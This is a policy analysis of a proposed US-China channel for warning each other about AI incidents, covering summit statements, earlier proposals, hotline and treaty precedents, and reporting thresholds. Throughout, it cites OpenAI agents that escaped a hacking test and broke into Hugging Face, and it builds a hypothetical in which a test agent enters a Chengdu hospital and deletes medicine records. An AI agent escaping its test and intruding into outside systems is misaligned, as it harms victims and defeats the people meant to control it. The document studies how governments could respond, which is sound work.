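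The United States gave its account the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to NPR's report in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

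| Subject | American statements, 20 November | Chinese account, 19 November, as Global Times and Bloomberg reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control |
| Rules | "Joint guardrails", without details | Closer coordination against safety risks, without details |
| Wider plans | Competition for AI supremacy continues | Greater cooperation on AI, and an action plan for the relationship |
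| Incident channel | No reported progress | No reported progress |

The two versions of human control are compatible but cover different things. Xi's also applies to civilian systems, but it is too general for anyone to show that a country had broken it. Bessent's is closer to a rule, but he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A missile defence system that picks its own targets might break the first wording and comply with the second. Neither government has published a text that would settle what they agreed on.

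### Whether the November exchange took place

No separate session between Bessent's and He's teams had been publicly reported by 21 November. On 19 November, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, a joint body for negotiating tariff cuts, had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The ministry would probably have announced an AI session too if one had taken place by then. However, the deadline it had given in September was still nine days away.

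The governments might also count the summit as the exchange. Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he travelled there with Trump. But even if the summit counts, neither government has announced any decision from it about the channel.

### What the governments have not published

The published agreement on the channel consists of one sentence from each government. Statements by officials add a little to this, mostly from Bessent.

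| Term | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Incidents" in the September texts; "serious incidents" in Bessent's speech | A definition, and whether near misses count |
| Clock | Bessent wants prompt warnings | A number of hours or days, and the moment they run from |
| Staff | Bessent and He lead the dialogue | Who sends and answers warnings, and whether somebody is always on duty |
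| Content of a warning | Nothing | Whether it must name the company, the model and the systems affected |
| Duties of the recipient | Nothing | Whether it must reply, investigate, keep the warning secret or hold back from retaliating |

*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bessent wants prompt warnings and said either side should be able to send them about incidents involving *its* models. This suggests that the country whose company built the model would send the warning.

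In the Hugging Face case, this would have left the United States with little to send. Under the published terms, American officials could reasonably have decided that the intrusion did not concern Beijing, because the damage was limited and there is no public sign that the agents entered a Chinese system. The same terms would also have let them decide that it did, because a Chinese laboratory running similar tests would have wanted to know.

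Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company. It would have shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so Washington could not have sent a useful warning before then. During that week only China would have had something to report, and it would have needed to ask whether an American company was responsible. Neither government has said whether the channel can be used for questions as well as warnings, or whether the government receiving a question would have to put it to its own developers.

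The gap over staffing could delay a warning. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach took nine days to get from a public inbox to the Australian prime minister's office. If each government named a contact and set a rule about whom to call after hours, a warning between them would not have to depend on who checks an inbox.

### What the United States wants, and what limits it

Trump has repeatedly argued that AI rules would slow American companies and help China. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, his administration urged other governments not to write rules specifically for AI. China signed the resulting Carolina Principles, which Chen described as a rare case of agreement between the two countries on technology. Later that month, Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

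These positions conflict less than they appear to. A government can warn another about an accident without stopping its own companies from training or releasing anything, so the channel threatens little of what Trump wants to protect. But Washington cannot reliably warn anyone unless developers report incidents to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major companies report serious incidents (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary and does not require such reports.

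Trump's talk of joint guardrails on 20 November was a clear change of tone. NPR linked the change to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. It is too early to tell whether he means binding rules, a reporting duty for companies or another round of talks.

The United States also wants to know what Chinese laboratories are doing. Before the September talks, American officials worried that a Chinese company might build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. They also wanted to raise distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, because they believe Chinese companies have copied American models this way. Bessent said in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

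That rivalry gives American officials a reason to keep warnings vague, because a useful account of a model's escape can reveal what the model can do. Chinese officials would have the same reason to say little about an accident at one of their laboratories.

### What China wants, and what limits it

According to Chen's sources, Chinese officials told their American counterparts several times before September that the AI talks were important, and they regarded the talks as a major result of the summit. They were interested partly in the safety of American AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Reuters that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. That concern seems fair given how OpenAI's agents behaved in 2026. China would gain from early notice of accidents at laboratories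 that it does not control and that test more capable models than its own.

Xi's emphasis on human control fits this concern and requires little of him. An incident channel would require more, because Chinese officials, who have never published even a count of AI incidents, would have to tell a rival about some of them.

Beijing also wants equal treatment. Before the September talks, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media argued that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. From that point of view, the US chip controls are the obvious grievance. China had wanted to reopen discussion of them for years, but Greer kept them out of the talks, and two months later the United States tightened them. Xi's remark in September about not guarding against each other was probably aimed partly at these controls.

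Bessent, China's main contact for warnings about AI accidents, is also one of the officials working to slow its AI industry. NPR describes him as more hawkish on China than Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who has favoured selling it American chips. On 20 November Trump said he wanted only older chips to go to China and would accept selling none at all. Bessent might still handle a warning honestly, but the Chinese officials who receive it have some reason to question his motives.

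The incident channel is also at risk because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and neither government has said what would happen to the channel if the truce collapsed. China could suspend the dialogue in response to new chip controls, or the new Democratic majorities in Congress could press Trump for stricter controls. The channel, which is meant for emergencies, would then be most likely to close when trust between the two governments was low. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives them one more chance to settle the channel's terms before the truce expires.

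## How a US-China incident channel could work: proposals and precedents

Washington and Beijing can draw on earlier work to set the channel's terms. Researchers in both countries have published proposals, and the two governments have had emergency lines since 1998, although some calls on them went unanswered. Older treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks also address questions the September announcements left open, such as how soon a country must give warning.

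### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, set out one of the fuller designs for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They want a standing body with four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
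- setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

The September agreement provides for a channel and an exchange of views, which partly covers the second and third functions. It does not mention shared definitions or reviews. A review would have been useful after the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's first statement needed correcting five weeks later.

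Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for military and non-military matters. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, since developers hold the logs. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

The two governments would introduce these measures in phases. If they start with definitions, they could spend months on wording before anyone has a number to call, and they already disagree on whether to say "AI" or "SI". In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests a quicker start, in which the relevant agencies name emergency contact points first and build more formal arrangements on them later.

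Karson Elmgren and a colleague, Clarissa Koh, had proposed a narrower plan after the May summit in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They wanted a voluntary line between civilian agencies, with regular non-emergency messages to keep it in working order. Under one option, the State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. China's Foreign Ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, which receives incident reports from Chinese companies. This would bring the channel closer to the people who have the information than the present arrangement, in which trade officials lead the talks.

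### Military talks and unanswered calls

Godek and Elmgren take their format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both countries discuss how to avoid accidents between their ships and aircraft. The meetings are narrow in subject and fairly low-key. A major general and a rear admiral led the delegations at one round in Qingdao, according to the South China Morning Post. In May 2026 the officers reviewed how both sides had carried out their rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026). This is much like the review Godek and Elmgren propose for AI.

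The agreement has not prevented every accident, and political disputes have interrupted the talks. In April 2001, three years into the agreement, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered, as they had after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In August 2022, Beijing suspended the maritime talks because of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Officers met again in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021, according to The Washington Times (2024).

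The defence line set up in 2008 failed in a case that resembles an AI accident. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian craft that had blown off course, while Washington said it was spying and shot it down. According to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. According to Elmgren and Koh, the line also requires 48 hours' notice for a call. OpenAI's agents needed only about three days to break into Hugging Face and take material from it.

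The same line reportedly worked in 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart after American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). China may have answered then because it wanted reassurance, whereas answering in 2023 would have meant talking to the government that had just shot down its balloon. If so, people are more likely to answer an AI warning that offers practical help, such as instructions for getting an agent out of a network.

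Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are usually among the first to be disrupted in a dispute. Using civilian agencies offers only partial protection, since China also suspended climate talks in 2022.

### Adding AI to an existing line

Another common model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. They are staffed day and night and exchange routine notices as well as urgent ones, so the staff get practice. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

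The State Department runs the American centre, with a military officer as deputy director. Elmgren and Koh suggest that an AI version could take its deputy from CAISI instead, which would put a diplomat and a technical expert in the same office.

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks Trump and Xi could follow the 1987 model if they avoid its limitations. Voluntary arrangements are weak partly because governments can easily leave them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

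### Duties to warn about nuclear accidents and disease

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, a country must "forthwith" notify states that an accident affects or may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details as they become available. Each country also names a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

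The duty applies if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety, even if nobody has died. A similar rule for AI could apply whenever an agent entered, or might have entered, a system in another country.

However, the convention sets no specific time limit for "forthwith", and it works partly because other countries can detect radiation. A government that stays silent about a large release knows that its neighbours will probably measure it. An AI agent can enter a foreign government's server without the owner noticing, as the case of Services Australia's portal shows.

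The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), do set a number. A country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. For most diseases, officials decide by asking four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
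4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Under the health regulations, two yes answers are enough to require notification, so officials can decide before they know the cause or the number of victims. The questions for an AI incident could be whether the agent is still active, whether it has disrupted an essential service, whether it has entered a system abroad, and whether the flaw it used exists elsewhere. The 24-hour deadline in the health regulations runs from the assessment, so a slow assessment delays it. The regulations try to limit this delay by requiring national authorities to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours.

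The WHO can also act on information from other sources. It can ask a government about a suspected outbreak, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. The WHO found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day, but Chinese officials did not provide it until 3 January. The right to ask was still useful because the WHO could use it without waiting for China to report.

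### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose that in March 2027 an American developer tests how well an AI agent can hack. The agent escapes from the test and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It deletes part of the database that lists patients' medicines, apparently to free disk space. Two hours after the break-in, the system fails and staff switch to paper. A nurse with an incomplete list gives one patient the same drug twice, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

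The developer's alarm goes off 20 hours after the break-in, and its staff link the agent to the hospital incident ten hours later. This is optimistic, since OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to link its agent to it. The times are invented, but the deadlines in the table come from the Chinese and American rules, assuming that both the outage and the escape are reportable.

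| Hours after the break-in | Event | Who knows whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital's network | Nobody |
| 2 | The medicine records fail | Nobody |
| 6 | The hospital's four-hour deadline for telling China's provincial internet regulator | Nobody |
| 20 | The developer's alarm goes off | Nobody |
| 30 | The developer connects its agent to the hospital | The developer |
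| 54 | 24-hour deadline if lives are at imminent risk | Perhaps an emergency authority in the United States |
| 102 | 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois | Officials in two states |
| 390 | 15-day deadline in California | Officials in three states |

*Noticing* fails if the alarm does not go off or nobody follows up on it. Chinese officials would then go for days with no explanation for the outage except a foreign address in the hospital's logs.

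*Classing* an incident is difficult even for an honest company. At hour 30 the developer knows that its agent deleted files at a hospital, but it doesn't know about the patient. The three state laws make loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer's lawyers might conclude that it has nothing to report, because the evidence that would change their minds is in a medical file in Chengdu.

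The federal government then has to classify the event again. Officials may decide that an event affecting one hospital is not serious enough for the channel, or wait for a fuller account, as OpenAI did before it told Services Australia. They may also hesitate if a summit or a new chip rule is a few days away.

*Telling* involves several handovers, and none of the state laws requires an office to pass the report to Washington at once. A sensible developer would call a federal official at hour 31. The official would then need to reach somebody in Beijing who could reach Chengdu. A useful first message could be short:

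- when the agent entered and which addresses it used
- what it deleted or changed, and whether copies exist
- whether the developer has stopped it
- which flaw let it in
- how to reach an engineer who can help

The reply should confirm receipt, ask for anything missing, and say what the hospital has found. It might also tell the developer about the patient, which could start New York's reporting deadline. But a warning could sit in an inbox, as OpenAI's did in Australia. The Chinese official who opens it may not know about the outage, because China sets no deadline for provincial offices to pass on reports of less serious incidents.

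*Checking* starts with the hospital's logs. If the times and addresses in the message match the logs, Chinese investigators can be fairly confident that the sender knows what the agent did, but they still can't tell whether the agent escaped or somebody sent it.

Beijing could save a day by asking Washington about the incident without waiting for a warning. At hour 6 it could send the addresses from the hospital's logs and ask whether an American developer was using them. Washington could ask the few companies that run such tests, and the developer could start searching its records 14 hours before its own alarm went off. A right to ask, with a 24-hour limit on the reply as in the health regulations, might therefore be more useful than a promise to warn.

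If a Chinese AI system damaged an American hospital's network, the incident might not be reported even to the Chinese government, because China's rules may not count damage to foreign networks. The hospital would then depend even more on Washington being able to ask Beijing about it.

### Which events should trigger a warning

Experts interviewed by VOA expect different thresholds. Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack shutting down a hospital.

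Elmgren and Koh's definition covers events that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response". A proposal titled *Incident reporting* instead sets numerical thresholds. Governments would have 48 hours to report an AI incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour.

The table applies these tests to the hospital case and to two real intrusions, as if the victims had been in China. The answers are interpretations of brief descriptions.

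| Test | Hospital in Chengdu | Intrusion like Hugging Face's | Breach like the Medicare portal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Elmgren and Koh: urgent large-scale response | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably not |
| *Incident reporting*: numerical limits | Yes, if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure | Only if the cost passed $200,000 | Probably not |

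Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply because a developer can see unauthorised access in its own logs, while harm is visible mostly to the victim. It would also produce the most warnings, so minor cases could fill a channel meant for emergencies. The governments could send warnings about harm or continuing danger immediately and put the rest in a weekly list, which would also give the staff routine messages to handle.

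A problem with the numerical proposal is that its 48-hour deadline is counted from the incident. A warning about the Hugging Face incident would have been due by 15 July at the latest, five days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

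### Whether domestic reporting has to come first

Triolo wants domestic reporting duties in place before the two governments agree on a threshold for warnings. Lee and Hedlin take a similar view in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, calling the lack of information from companies a more urgent problem than the threshold. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for the government to receive reports of AI breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone to use them.

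Elmgren and Koh agree that poor information at home could cause confusion, but they would start work on the channel anyway. They argue that the channel will take time to negotiate and that AI risks are growing too fast to wait for mature reporting systems.

They seem to be right about the order. The two governments can name contacts and agree on a message format without a new law, and a victim's government could use the channel to ask questions even if companies had no duty to report. Some companies will also volunteer the information, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. But Triolo's point holds when no reports come through, because silence will be little evidence that nothing has happened until companies have to report.

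### How much the talks should try to do

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* in July, before the governments agreed on a channel. They wanted the dialogue to remain a technical exchange in which experts would compare how they test models and reduce risks, and neither side would have to make concessions in return for the other's cooperation. They thought Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious, and they opposed former White House official Chris McGuire's goal of some limits on both countries' AI development.

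The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also proposes beginning with how to test models for extreme risks. It reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results of the Shanghai AI Lab's own tests as similar to his company's.

An incident channel is compatible with this approach. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two sides might commit to contacting each other about urgent developments between meetings. Technical talks would also help officials understand any warning they received. But experts alone cannot decide whether to tell a rival that an American company has damaged a hospital, so the channel also needs someone with political authority.

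The 2024 meeting in Geneva shows the need for preparation, though accounts differ on what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead says the problem was that both sides lacked technical capacity and authority. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the meeting "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (2026) because the governments had not agreed on an agenda or on what they expected from it.

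Xiao writes that China has called for substantive technical discussion in the new talks but has not publicly set out clear objectives of its own, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda. She faults Washington for seeking cooperation on risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, and asks both sides to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit.

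Chinese scholars rarely make the first point so openly, and Beijing could address it with little effort by publishing the kinds of incident it wants to hear about. A Chinese list would also show whether "loss of control" means the same thing to both governments. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that shared words such as "secure" and "controllable" can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's technology industry.

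Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for the talks. The seven former US officials gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The six participants in unofficial AI dialogues were more hopeful. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the ratings give some reason to keep the first agreement small.

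### Whether the agencies could handle a warning

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who understand frontier models are not the people with power. CAISI has agreements to test models from five leading American developers, but these are voluntary. The Treasury leads the dialogue but has a small staff and little experience with AI. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but it also hacks foreign systems, so it is a poor choice for reassuring China about hacking.

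In April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Lee and Hedlin put the centre's annual budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

China's Foreign Ministry lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the agencies that regulate AI. Chinese experts have formed an AI safety network. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not. Many specialists work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its logs, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovene version of Lee and Hedlin's essay.

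These are serious obstacles to joint rules on releasing models, but a warning requires less. Each side needs someone who can read a log, someone who can get a response from a company, and someone authorized to speak to the other government. The shortage of experts would be a bigger problem at the checking stage, when officials have to judge whether a company's account of its agent is plausible.

### Secrets, disbelief and cover for an attack

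A warning can reveal what a country's models can do. Much of this risk is manageable, because a hospital that an AI agent has broken into needs addresses, times and repair instructions, not the model's design. It is harder to leave out the software flaw that let the agent in. If the same software runs in thousands of other places, the receiving government could use the information to attack them before anyone fixes the flaw. The sender could reduce this danger by telling the software's maker first, but only if a repair takes hours rather than weeks. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

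The receiving government may also not believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either side could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In the balloon case, China's claim of an accident did not persuade Washington. A warning that is not believed might even do harm, because it confirms which country the agent came from.

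But the victim may find out who was responsible anyway, and a government that had stayed silent would then look guilty. Hugging Face, for example, found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. A warning is also more believable if it arrives before the victim has identified the culprit, and if the sender helps repair the damage. Advance notice could help too. Ruhl points to a 1971 agreement under which Washington and Moscow warned each other of some planned missile launches, and suggests similar notices for major AI training runs. Governments might resist these notices more than warnings about accidents, because they would reveal their companies' plans.

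The American defence think tank CNAS (2024) proposed ways for drones to show that their operators have lost control of them. Developers could similarly label the network traffic of AI agents they are testing, so that a victim would know whom to call. An escaped agent might remove the label, and an attacker could forge one, so labels would help mainly with the simplest accidents.

Forgery is part of a larger worry that a government could attack on purpose and then report an accident. Detailed logs would not expose the lie, since an attacker also knows what its agent did. Investigators would have to look at what the agent took, whether the report omitted any back doors, and whether such "accidents" kept happening at places of military interest. Giving outside investigators the kind of access OpenAI gave METR and Redwood would provide better evidence, but no government is likely to allow that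 for a secret programme.

The channel would not make this deception much easier, because a government can already claim an accident through an embassy or the press. The danger is that the recipient relaxes its defenses. The terms should therefore specify that a warning does not oblige anyone to accept the explanation, stop defending a network or give up the right to respond. Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments about attribution out of the channel and handle clear state attacks elsewhere. Their rule on attribution seems sensible, but it needs an exception for identifying an agent's owner, since the most useful fact in the Chengdu message is that the agent belongs to an American company.
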